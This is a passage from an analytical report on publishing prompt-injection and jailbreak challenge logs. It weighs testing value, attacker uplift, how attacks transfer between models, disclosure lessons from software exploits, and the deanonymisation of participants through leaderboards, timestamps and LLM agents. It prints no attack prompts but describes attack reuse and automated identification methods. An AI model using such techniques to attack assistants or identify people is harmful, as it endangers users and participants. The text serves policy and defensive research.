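Even a good result on that test would overstate a model's safety, because a real attacker who saw the old attacks fail would write new ones. Dziemian and colleagues note that such adaptive attacks have beaten defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. A replay is more informative when the attacks work, since that proves the weakness exists. A company can also replay old attacks after each update to check that weaknesses it fixed haven't returned.

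### What happens when developers train on a log

Publishing a log can make it less useful as a test, because developers may train on it, sometimes openly. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a detector trained on some of 272 attacks from *LLMail-Inject* and evaluated on the rest. The *LLMail-Inject* organisers encourage training on their data but recommend splitting it by team and phase, because otherwise near-copies of the same attack can end up in both sets.

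It's hard to measure how much this inflates scores. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a popular public detector got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data and a score of zero on 200 unfamiliar examples from another dataset, JBB-Behaviors. The researchers call this evidence of memorisation. But JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, half harmful and half harmless, with no injection or jailbreak added. A detector trained to recognise prompt injections could fail on it without having memorised anything.

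*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) has a similar problem. It compares safety filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones that the researchers wrote. Every filter was less accurate on the new prompts, by as much as 57.2 percentage points. But the public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones hid the harm in a plausible context, so the new ones would have been harder even for a filter trained on neither set.

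The results of a more controlled experiment are less worrying. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained two older models on HarmBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. Attack success fell by 27.9% on average on HarmBench and by 26.1% on a new dataset, so the models had apparently learned to resist attacks more generally instead of just memorising the test. Newer models had also improved on older ones almost as much on the new dataset as on HarmBench. The researchers attribute most of this improvement to better training methods, not to leaked test data.

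Training on a prompt-injection log might have a different effect, because hundreds of thousands of attempts to make an assistant send the same email give a model more chances to learn a narrow trick. If training on a log makes models safer in general, the log has been useful even if it no longer works as a test. But outsiders can't tell from a good score whether a model has become safer in general or only learned a narrow trick. They would need to test it on new attacks of similar difficulty.

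### Public and private test sets

A tester can avoid this problem by keeping the attacks private. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the industry consortium MLCommons tested eight downloadable models on 264 harmful requests, first as they were and then rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The consortium withholds the attack prompts, templates and code to stop developers from tuning their models to the test and to avoid helping attackers. It keeps the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

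Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be truly robust, may have misunderstood the rewritten requests, or may have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. The automated judges may also have been wrong. They tended to classify safe answers as unsafe, and the researchers excluded one of their twelve attacks from the analysis because of a limitation in the evaluation. Reading the prompts and answers could help explain the result, but for now only the consortium and the people it approves can do so, and other readers have to rely on them. The consortium's contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which also make models.

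A private set of attacks also may not stay private, because testing a closed model requires sending the attacks to the company that runs it. Gray Swan, which tests models against its full benchmark on request, faces this problem whenever a model runs on its developer's computers. The developer could promise not to train on the attacks, but outsiders would have to trust that promise too. Testers therefore need to replace private attacks regularly as well, though less often than public ones.

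One compromise is to publish part of the test. AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, divided between a public practice set and a private set used for the official score. If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public prompts has probably learned them specifically. The study of safety filters needed this comparison but could not make it, because its new prompts were of a different kind. Marker strings, which help developers keep published data out of training, could keep the public set useful for longer, but only if developers look for them.

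A delay may be a better compromise than a permanent split. An organiser could use a set of attacks privately for a year, then replace it and publish the old set with the models' responses. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the attack file at the start would let readers confirm later that nobody had altered it. Once the old set was public, researchers could check every score from that year, and developers could train on the old attacks without spoiling the current test. The main drawback is that a mistake in the scores might go unnoticed for a year while customers used those scores to choose a model.

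## How much does a published log help attackers?

An old attack that still works is useful both to a company testing its next model and to anyone who wants to attack the current one. Attacker uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a log than without it. A log full of effective attacks provides little uplift if the attacker could easily have found equally good ones elsewhere.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) make the same comparison for AI research in general. They use the term "counterfactual possession" for knowledge that attackers would have obtained anyway, for example by discovering it themselves. Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Publication therefore helps attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to find it on their own.

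### Measuring uplift

For prompt injection, uplift depends heavily on how many times the attacker can try. Suppose an attack that somebody invents works 0.5% of the time, and one copied from a log works 50% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues report similar figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's 2026 competition. If every try is independent, these are the chances of succeeding at least once:

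| Tries | Without the log | With the log | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 50% | 49.5 points |
| 10 | 4.9% | 99.9% | 95 points |
| 100 | 39.4% | Nearly 100% | 60.6 points |
| 500 | 91.8% | Nearly 100% | 8.2 points |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | Nearly 100% | 0.7 points |

A published log helps attackers most when they can make only a few attempts. An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed without it, so the log mainly saves them time. This calculation is crude because some copied attacks never work again and people improve with practice.

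An attacker who sends a victim 500 strange emails will probably attract attention, and AI companies suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests. But an attacker can build an imitation of the victim's assistant on the same commercial model, practise on that, and send the victim only the version that worked. A published log helps less the easier it is to practise this way. It could save more work when the real system has filters or instructions that the attacker can't reproduce, although attacks from the log are then also less likely to work.

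Success rates are also only a rough guide to harm. An attacker who wants a company's customer list gains nothing from a trick that makes an assistant send a harmless word to a stranger, unless the same trick also gets the list.

The best way to measure uplift would be a randomised experiment. Researchers could give people of varying skill the same target and time limit, let a random half read the log, and let the other half read only what was already public. They could then compare how many in each group succeeded, and how quickly. Neither Gray Swan nor the *LLMail-Inject* organisers ran such an experiment, so the available evidence is indirect.

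### Techniques, working attacks and dangerous answers

A log can help an attacker in three ways, which call for different levels of skill and last for different lengths of time:

- **Reusable techniques.** A reader learns a way of wording or disguising an attack and applies it to a new goal or model. This takes some skill, but the technique can outlast any particular model.
- **Working attacks on live systems.** A reader copies an attack without needing to understand it. The benefit ends when the company changes the system enough to stop that attack.
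- **Dangerous content in the model's replies.** A reader simply reads the answer. No skill at attacking models is necessary, and no later update to the model can take the answer back.

When a game uses made-up secrets, such as the access codes in Tensor Trust, the model's replies are useless outside the game. The organisers only have to consider how much the techniques and working attacks could help attackers.

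The model's replies are the main danger in a weapons log, such as the one from Anthropic's public test of its classifiers. Uplift is the help an attacker gains beyond what is already available, so a reply that only repeats a textbook adds little. But a log would collect many replies in one place and show which ones the judge had accepted. Those verdicts would themselves be valuable to someone with no training in chemistry, who would struggle to tell a good reply from a wrong one that sounds confident.

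Removing the successful replies from an attack log would not remove all the dangerous content. A failed attempt can contain part of an answer, and a knowledgeable participant may have put technical details into the question. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss research on pathogens and nuclear weapons as well as software. For dangerous answers, pathogens and nuclear weapons are a better comparison than software, because defenders may have no quick remedy for what an attacker learns.

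### Attacks that work on other models

The best evidence on how widely a logged attack can be reused comes from Dziemian and colleagues, who reran Gray Swan's benchmark on all 13 models from the competition and two others. They used a slightly smaller set for four models that can't process images. The results depended strongly on which model an attack had originally succeeded against.

| Model the attacks originally beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
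|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Opus was the most robust model in the competition, and Qwen was the easiest to attack in the reruns. Attacks therefore tended to work on models weaker than the one they were written for, and rarely on stronger ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit a more basic weakness to get past strong safety training, and that most models share this weakness.

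Another possible explanation is that the attacks on Opus come from easier scenarios. Participants beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, but beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If those 13 scenarios were easy on every model, attacks from them would work on many models regardless of technique. Comparing attacks on different models within the same scenario would help separate the two explanations. The top row of the table is also based on only 44 attacks.

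The potential uplift is concentrated in a tiny part of the log. About 67 of the benchmark attacks (2.5%) worked on Opus, including at least 22 of the 44 that had worked on it before. The other 2,635 attacks therefore produced at most about 45 successes, a rate of under 2%. Somebody using only those attacks would have done less than 1.5 percentage points better than the participants, who succeeded in 0.5% of attempts.

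A full log that named the models and recorded the outcomes would make the best attacks easy to find. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, and a reader could sort the log by outcome to get the 60 or so that worked. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that there are about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads), too many for anyone to find good attacks by trying texts at random. People search much more cleverly than that, but a list of successes would still save them a lot of work.

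Attackers can also learn skills from a log that few people have. Dziemian and colleagues attribute each of the four most widely applicable attack templates to a single participant. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time that participants discovered templates like these. Publishing the templates would let anyone use them.

The attacks would usually be less useful to real attackers than these figures suggest. Each rerun used the scenario the participant had written the attack for, so the test measured transfer between models but not between tasks. An attacker with a different target would have to adapt the attack without the inside information that participants had.

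The 95 Qwen attacks that Gray Swan released fit the pattern in the table, but they might still help someone attack other downloadable models.

### Writing new attacks from an old log

An attacker can also use a log to learn how to write new attacks, as GPT-5.4 did when it wrote 500 new prompts for the *LLMail-Inject* organisers. It read successful attacks in batches of ten, and after each batch it updated a list of techniques and a set of instructions for writing new attacks. Of the 500 prompts, 90 (18%) succeeded on GPT-5.4 mini and 10 (2%) on GPT-5.2. A prompt counted as successful if it made the model take any unauthorised action with its email tool.

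The result shows that the log helps in writing new attacks, even against models much newer than those in the competition. A determined attacker who also refined the failed prompts could probably do better. Once the log existed, the test required little human skill. Attackers who could not apply the techniques themselves could have a language model do it, which would extend the Goldilocks zone to less capable people.

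*LLMail-Inject* doesn't report a comparison in which GPT-5.4 wrote attacks without the log, so the experiment doesn't show how much the log helped. GPT-5.4 reached 18% with the log, which would be a gain of one percentage point if it could have reached 17% from general knowledge alone, or 15 points if it would have reached only 3%.

The missing control arm would be easy to run against GPT-5.4 mini. If GPT-5.4 wrote another 500 prompts without the summary and 12% of them succeeded, the estimated uplift would be 6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points. A test against GPT-5.2 would have to be larger because successes were so rare. Researchers would need about 2,300 prompts in each arm to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% success rate from a 1% rate.

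A third arm could use a summary of other public attacks, because an organiser deciding whether to release a new log needs to know what it would add to those already available. The tenth log of similar attacks will probably add much less than the first. The uplift may be smaller still for anyone with access to a good automated attacker.

### What happened after people published software exploits

Researchers have much more data on software flaws than on attacks on AI models. When somebody finds a software flaw, the maker usually writes a fix, called a patch, that users have to install. Somebody may also publish exploit code, a working demonstration of how to attack the flaw. Publishing a successful attack on an AI model is similar to publishing exploit code.

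Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) examines nearly 60,000 flaws published between 2017 and 2020. Among the flaws that criminals exploited, those with public exploit code had almost 15 times as much attack activity as those without, spread over six times as many organisations. When the code appeared before the patch, attacks came 98 days earlier on average. Organisations also took longer to fix their systems when the code came first, averaging 63 days compared with 53 when the patch came first.

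Cyentia Institute concludes that publishing exploit code before a patch harms defenders. It tested only two other explanations for the earlier attacks, that early code leads to faster fixes or to faster detection of attacks, but says it ruled out every alternative. It did not rule out that researchers tend to write exploit code for the flaws criminals already find most attractive, in which case some of the extra attacks would have happened without the code. Kenna Security, which commissioned the research, sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first.

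In the same data, public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers therefore exploited a much larger share of the flaws with public code (20%) than of those without it (about 2.6%), but most flaws with public code still had no recorded attack.

Other studies find that attacks rise or come sooner after disclosure. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises research by Bilge and Dumitras on 18 flaws that attackers had been using in secret. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Those flaws had already proved useful to attackers, so the increase is probably far larger than after a typical disclosure.

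*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared security flaws fully disclosed to the public with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and reach more targets, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. This may be because attackers have a fairly fixed amount of time and switch to whatever is easiest to exploit. Full disclosure had a greater effect when many flaws were being reported at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to deal with them all.

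A recent natural experiment also suggests that attackers' capacity is limited. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that those firms' disclosures of flaws more than doubled relative to those of Chinese firms, which had no access. The number of the group's flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to other large firms, roughly in line with disclosures. Yet the number of newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

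That result is reassuring, but Mosk can rule out only a doubling of the number exploited, not a moderate increase. The firms also generally had a fix ready when they disclosed a flaw, while people who publish attacks on language models usually don't.

*Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) describes the same selectiveness in criminal markets. The ready-made attack kits that criminals buy have typically contained only three or four exploits in recent years, and attackers use an exploit widely for almost two years before replacing it. If attackers treat challenge logs the same way, most of the harm from releasing 8,648 successful attacks will come from the few that are easy to copy and work on many models. An organiser should therefore judge a log's risk by those attacks rather than by the average one.

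### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The biggest difference from software flaws is that prompt injection can't be patched in the ordinary sense. A programmer can often remove a software flaw by changing a few lines of code. A company can train its model to resist a published injection, but the model still reads instructions and data as one stretch of text. Damianakis and Psounis describe broad agreement among experts that prompt injection can only be contained, and OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both said so publicly. Shevlane and Dafoe warned in 2020 that disclosure might favour defenders less in AI than it often does in software.

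Publishing a log may be like publishing exploit code before the patch, even if companies have already blocked the exact attacks in the log. Cyentia Institute found that exploit code was most harmful when it was published before the patch.

Other differences make publication riskier for AI than for software. An exploit for one company's software usually doesn't work on a competitor's product, whereas the attacks that beat Opus worked on models from many companies. An organiser who wants to warn the affected companies before publishing may therefore have to contact many of them, including some that had nothing to do with the challenge. Copying a prompt also takes less skill than adapting exploit code. Finally, a jailbreak log can contain the dangerous answer itself, whereas exploit code doesn't contain the data a criminal might steal with it.

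One difference that favours defenders is how quickly a fix can reach users. Many organisations are very slow to install software patches. In Cyentia Institute's data, they took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days for Linux and SAP. In contrast, a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can update it for every customer at once. People who run their own copies of a downloadable model still have to switch to a new version themselves.

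Attacks on AI models are also less reliable than good exploit code. An attack that works half the time may be enough for a criminal who can target thousands of people, but it's a poor choice for someone who has one chance and doesn't want the victim to notice.

Judging by the software evidence, publishing effective attacks on live models will probably make real attacks start sooner and reach more people. But that evidence doesn't imply that attacks on AI models would become 15 times as common, or that their total number would rise at all.

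### Has anyone used a challenge log in a real attack?

Prompt injection already affects real products. Damianakis and Psounis mention attacks that could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything, run an attacker's code through GitHub Copilot, and take over accounts through an AI-powered browser. In their introduction, they present these as working attacks that the products' makers confirmed, and they don't connect any of them to a challenge log. The lack of a connection is weak evidence that publishing logs is safe, because they were classifying attacks, not tracing where attackers learned them.

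Injections are also appearing on ordinary websites. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections at more than 12,000, or about one in 100,000. They also cite Google's finding that malicious injections on the web rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Several large logs had come out before then, but people had also started using many more AI agents, which gave attackers more reason to plant injections, so the increase alone can't show whether the logs had any effect.

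It's hard to trace an attack back to a log. Two people can come up with the same wording independently, or copy it from the same forum, so a matching phrase doesn't prove that an attacker used the log. An attacker can also take a technique from the log and change the wording completely. And people who look for injections may never see one hidden in a private email.

Evidence of attacks can arrive late even in software, where security firms watch for attacks and keep public catalogues of them. Mosk studied exploited flaws in products from Chinese firms, many of them in routers and cameras, and found that the first evidence of an attack typically appeared 175 days after the flaw became public. For the large American firms in the study, it typically appeared on the day of disclosure. A few months without reported misuse after a log's release would therefore be weak evidence that no one was misusing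 it.

Researchers could still look for copying directly by comparing the injections found in web scans with those in published logs, and checking whether distinctive wording appeared on the web only after a log came out. Long matching passages with unusual details would be good evidence that somebody had copied from the log. A lack of matches would be less informative, since an attacker can use a language model to reword an attack in seconds.

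### The arguments for and against publishing

Supporters of publication argue that attackers already share their methods, so keeping logs secret mainly withholds those methods from defenders. Much attack material is already public, including everything in PICorpus. Ordinary chats in WildChat also show people copying jailbreaks from one another.

But those copies also show that people reuse attacks once they can find them easily. Most of the public attacks come from games against models that are now weak, so they are a poor substitute for attacks on the best current model. The argument is strong for a log of familiar tricks and much weaker for something like the 44 attacks on Opus. Attackers who have found a reliable method may also keep it to themselves, because a company is more likely to block a method that everyone is using.

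A second argument is that defenders need the same data as attackers. Large AI companies often get it privately, as they did from Gray Swan, so publication matters more to academics and small firms. A small company building an email assistant can ask Gray Swan to test its model, but the score won't include examples for training a detector, which a full public log would provide. However, an attacker needs only one attack that works, while the company has to learn to resist many.

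*LLMail-Inject* acknowledges that its dataset has clear dual-use risks, meaning that it can help attackers as well as defenders. As evidence of the dataset's defensive value, it cites the success of the improved defences in the challenge's second phase. This is a good reason to collect and study attacks but a weaker reason to publish them, because the organisers improved the defences before the second phase, using data they already had.

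Supporters also argue that secrecy delays fixes, and there is good evidence for this in software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) found that disclosure made software makers 137% more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. This is compatible with Cyentia Institute's finding that early exploit code failed to speed up fixes, because Cyentia measured how quickly organisations fixed their own systems, not how quickly makers released patches.

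Publishing a bad score may pressure an AI company to respond, even if the attacks aren't published. But the company can dismiss a bad score as the result of an unrealistic test more easily than it can dismiss thousands of attacks that anyone can try.

For most prompt injections, opponents of publication are right that attackers benefit immediately, while defenders get only a partial remedy that takes time to build. Partial protection can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks much harder, as the language-model judge did in *LLMail-Inject*. Old attacks can also become less useful to attackers when a company retrains its model, while researchers continue to learn from them.

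Their other main argument is that a list of successes saves attackers the work of searching. This applies most strongly to a benchmark, because its organisers have already removed the failures and often the near-duplicates. A small set of successful attacks can therefore help attackers more than a much larger set of failures. Publishing only the best examples gives attackers the most useful part of the log and leaves out much of what researchers need, though organisers may see it as the cautious choice.

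## What do the logs reveal about participants, and what are participants owed?

Publishing a log can also make the people who wrote the attacks look bad. Their rows may show, out of context, repeated requests for hateful text, hundreds of failures on an easy level, or a long session during working hours. Organisers usually replace names with codes before publishing. How well that protects participants depends on what else is in the log and what the public can find elsewhere.

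### Routes to a name

Logs can identify participants most directly through personal details in the prompts they wrote. A participant attacking an email assistant might sign a fake message with their real name out of habit, or paste in a real work email to make the fake one look convincing.

Session codes and timestamps reveal more about participants than they seem to. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* includes a sample of HackAPrompt's released practice log, in which times are recorded to the microsecond and several attempts within two minutes share a session code. The code links everything a person tried in one visit, and the times suggest their time zone and whether they were playing at work.

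The language of the prompts can also help identify a participant. If a contest has a few hundred entrants and only one code includes prompts in Slovenian, a reader has a good clue to who is behind it. The clue isn't conclusive, because people also switch languages as an attack technique, as one prize winner described doing in Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*.

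Writing style is a less obvious clue to who wrote a prompt. In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) tested whether short prompts can identify their author. They took 20 prompts from each of 1,034 users of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Half of the prompts were under about 100 characters long. In each round, they trained a program on 16 prompts from each of about 828 users, then used it to identify who had written two others. It picked the right user 64% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. A version that used only words and pairs of words scored 63%, so vocabulary accounted for nearly all of the accuracy. After another model reworded the prompts, accuracy fell to 43%.

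Vocabulary reflects topic as well as style. Somebody who asks for the same kind of story every day is easy to recognise by topic, but in a challenge everyone writes about the same thing. The program was also poor at detecting whether a prompt came from a known user. When Patel and colleagues set the threshold so that it accepted unknown users as often as it rejected known ones, even the best version misclassified 38% of each group.

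Style analysis therefore works best with a short list of candidates, which a challenge's leaderboard can provide. It also requires samples of each candidate's writing. But if a participant posts one of their attacks on a blog, style analysis is unnecessary, because anyone can search the log for that text and find the participant's code and every other attempt under it.

The company that runs the model may not need any of these clues to identify participants. People who practised on GPT models in HackAPrompt's online playground had to supply their own OpenAI key, so OpenAI received the same prompts at the same times from its own customers' accounts. It could have matched them to the published rows for as long as it kept its records.

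### When a leaderboard gives the code away

Contest publicity can reveal who participants are even when the logs replace their names with codes. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) told teams to sign in with a GitHub account and promised a live scoreboard.

Suppose a similar contest runs for six weeks, and its leaderboard shows when each team first solved each level. The organiser later publishes the log with a random code in place of each team's name. An old screenshot of the leaderboard shows that a team called Marzipan solved level 7 at 21:14 on a Tuesday. Another 59 teams also solved that level. If their times were spread evenly over the 60,480 minutes of the contest, there is only a 0.1% chance that any of them solved it in the same minute as Marzipan. The code that the log lists as solving level 7 at that time therefore almost certainly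 belongs to Marzipan.

Rounding the times to the nearest day can still leave a team identifiable if the leaderboard gives dates for several of its solved levels. On average, 1.4 of the other teams would have solved level 7 on the same day as Marzipan, so that date alone would not reliably identify the team. But suppose the leaderboard gives dates for three levels, and all 60 teams solved all three. If the dates were independent, the chance that another team matched Marzipan on every one would be at most 59/42³, or about 0.08%. Matches would be more common in practice because teams often solve several levels in one weekend. Even so, a team with a dozen solved levels would usually stand out.

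The leaderboard showed only that Marzipan was good at the game. Marzipan is one person, Ines, who uses the same username on GitHub, where her profile lists her employer. Anyone can now read all 1,900 of her attempts, including some from weekday mornings and one in which she wrote a fake complaint using her manager's real name.

In the real contest, the winners would be the easiest to identify. Microsoft announced that the top four teams had solved 36, 36, 35 and 35 levels, gave a name or online handle for each winner, and named the employer of two of the teams. A reader could probably narrow the winners down to a few codes by counting the levels solved under each code in the log. The winners had chosen to talk to Microsoft about their success, so the exposure may not bother them. Unlike the announcement, though, the log also includes their failures.

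### People who never entered

A log can expose people who had nothing to do with the challenge. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found numerous attempts in WildChat to jailbreak the model into giving out phone numbers or home addresses.

Publishing such an attempt can reveal who somebody was looking for, even if the model refused. If the model gave the correct address, the log spreads it further. If it made one up, the log attaches a false address to a real name and may draw a stranger who lives there into someone else's dispute. The person named hasn't agreed to this and probably doesn't know the log exists.

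Logs from challenges with fictional inboxes or made-up secrets are unlikely to reveal much about real people, because participants have little reason to mention them. The risk is greater when participants can choose their own topics, as they could in Anthropic's 2022 log, or try to make a model spread misinformation, as at DEF CON in 2023. A filter for phone numbers and email addresses would miss a false accusation against a named neighbour.

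### What organisers promised, and how they checked

The table compares what three organisers told participants with how they described the published data.

| Challenge | Notice to participants | Description of the data | Identifying fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt playground, 2023 | Collection "for research purposes" | "Anonymized" | Session code and time |
| SaTML, 2024 | Research use and possible publication | No sensitive attributes found | Code for each attacker, name of the defending team |
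| *LLMail-Inject*, 2024–25 | Publication of a dataset | No personal information | Team code and time |

SaTML gave participants the clearest notice. According to *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, both the rules and the chat interface warned that their conversations could be "open-sourced by the competition organizers", so participants would see the warning as they typed.

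The statement about sensitive attributes is less reassuring, because the organisers did not explain how they had looked for them. The term also usually refers to facts such as someone's health, religion or sexuality, so a log can contain no sensitive attributes and still identify people. In the sample record, a code hides the attacker's identity, but the name of the team that wrote the defence is visible.

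*LLMail-Inject* states that participants knew about publication. The challenge's entry rules support this, since they mention a public dataset and give the organisers an irrevocable licence to use the entries.

The log may contain personal information. The inbox was fictional, so most participants had no reason to write about themselves, but among so many attempts there could easily be exceptions. The organisers' description of the data doesn't mention a cleaning step. Even if no prompt contains personal information, each attempt carries a team code that somebody may be able to link to a GitHub account.

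HackAPrompt's playground notice was the weakest of the three. HackAPrompt advised people who did not want to share their data to avoid the site or run their own copy, but the notice did not mention publication. The same page explained that experiments on the site did not automatically count as competition entries. A visitor could reasonably have thought the playground was for private practice, but playground prompts make up over 90% of the published log.

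Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0* lists an open dataset among the competition's goals, so people who had read about the competition may have expected publication. But anyone could use the playground without entering, so some users may not have expected it. "Pseudonymous" would also be more accurate than "anonymized" for a log with session codes and exact times.

### Lessons from AOL and WildChat

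The best-known case of codes failing to hide people's identities is from 2006, when the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches by more than 650,000 people, with a number in place of each user's name. *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a New York Times report on how reporters identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town and for several people with her surname. When a reporter read her some of the searches, she confirmed they were hers.

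Few of those searches would have identified her on their own, but the number linked them together, which made her identifiable. A session or team code links entries in a challenge log in the same way. AOL took the file down within three days, but other people had already copied it, and copies are still online.

WildChat's creators were much more careful. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that they asked users twice for consent to collect and publish their conversations. *WildFeedback* (2024) describes how they also used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details in at least ten languages. Zhao and colleagues concluded that tracing a conversation back to an individual was "not feasible".

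That was too optimistic. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a different detector on a sample of the cleaned conversations, and it flagged personal details in over 70% of the queries. This figure overstates the danger, because the detector also flagged organisations, fictional characters and bits of computer code. But when the researchers checked the rarer categories by hand, including email and street addresses, almost all the labels were correct, and many of the details, including a passport number, belonged to real people.

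Almost 15% of the queries also mentioned a sensitive topic, such as sexual preferences or drug use, that this kind of detector isn't designed to find. WildChat's creators removed more data after researchers told them what remained, but anyone who had downloaded the earlier version could have kept it.

Challenge logs probably contain fewer personal details than WildChat, because participants are attacking a model instead of asking for help with something like a job application. But the tools used to clean WildChat would miss some of the details that do appear.

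### Identifying people with language models

Reporters identified Thelma Arnold from her AOL searches. Three studies of interviews that Anthropic published show that a language model with web search can now do similar work for a few dollars or less.

In December 2025, Anthropic released transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals about their use of AI. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that discussed a publication. Li had a model search the web for matching work and then checked the strongest matches by hand. Six interviews matched specific publications, including some theses, which have only one author. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

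The interviews could embarrass the scientists who gave them. Some had criticised colleagues, admitted that they lacked confidence in their technical skills, or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules.

Li contacted Anthropic the day after the release and suggested hiding the data, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Many could have taken this to mean that nobody would be able to identify them.

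In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on 33 of the scientists. They judged that their agent had identified nine correctly and two incorrectly. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%). They accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four searches and the model was highly confident in at least two. This rule filters out lucky guesses, but not mistakes that the model makes repeatedly. None of the three studies had a list of the interviewees' real identities to check its matches against.

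Both teams also ran tests where they knew the answers. Lermen and colleagues started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names and other direct identifiers, and an agent then searched the web for the person. It identified 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, for $1 to $4 per profile. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide, so the agent would probably identify a smaller share of people who are.

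Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had answered questions under their own names on Reddit. They tested 15 combinations of model and settings, and the best five each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three downloadable models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

Masking names did little to prevent identification. In a sample of 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified, at least one model could still identify 85% of the people after software masked names and similar details. The remaining clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a number of years. The test somewhat favoured the attackers, because the subjects all had public profiles and the researchers had told the model writing the interviews to include as many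 facts about each person as it naturally could.

None of these experiments used a challenge log. Interviewers ask people about their work, but most attack prompts contain almost no biographical detail, so an agent would find fewer clues in the text itself. The bigger risk in a log comes from codes and timestamps, which an agent could combine with leaderboards, GitHub profiles and blog posts.

An organiser could measure that risk before publishing, because it knows who the participants are. It could give an agent the planned release and access to the web, then count how many participants the agent correctly identifies. If the cost per person were the same as in the Hacker News test, checking all 839 *LLMail-Inject* participants would cost less than $3,400.

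The organiser should count wrong matches too. In Wen and Li's experiments, a model sometimes found the right person in its search results but chose someone else. In 82% of those cases, it named a specific wrong person. If the log contained weapons questions, such an error could link an uninvolved person to a request for a bomb recipe.

### The law in outline

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organisers based in the EU, and to many outside it who offer a service to people there. It covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data.

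The law usually treats pseudonymous data as either personal or anonymous. If the organiser keeps a list that links codes to accounts, the log is still personal data for the organiser. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that the same data might not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The ruling is of limited help for a public release, because the recipients could include someone able to identify participants from screenshots of the leaderboard.

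Whether a log is anonymous under the GDPR depends on all the means of identification that somebody is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. When identifying a person took a skilled investigator several days, an organiser could argue that nobody was likely to try. That argument is much harder to make when identification costs fifty cents a transcript, so a log that seemed anonymous in 2023 might not pass the same test today.

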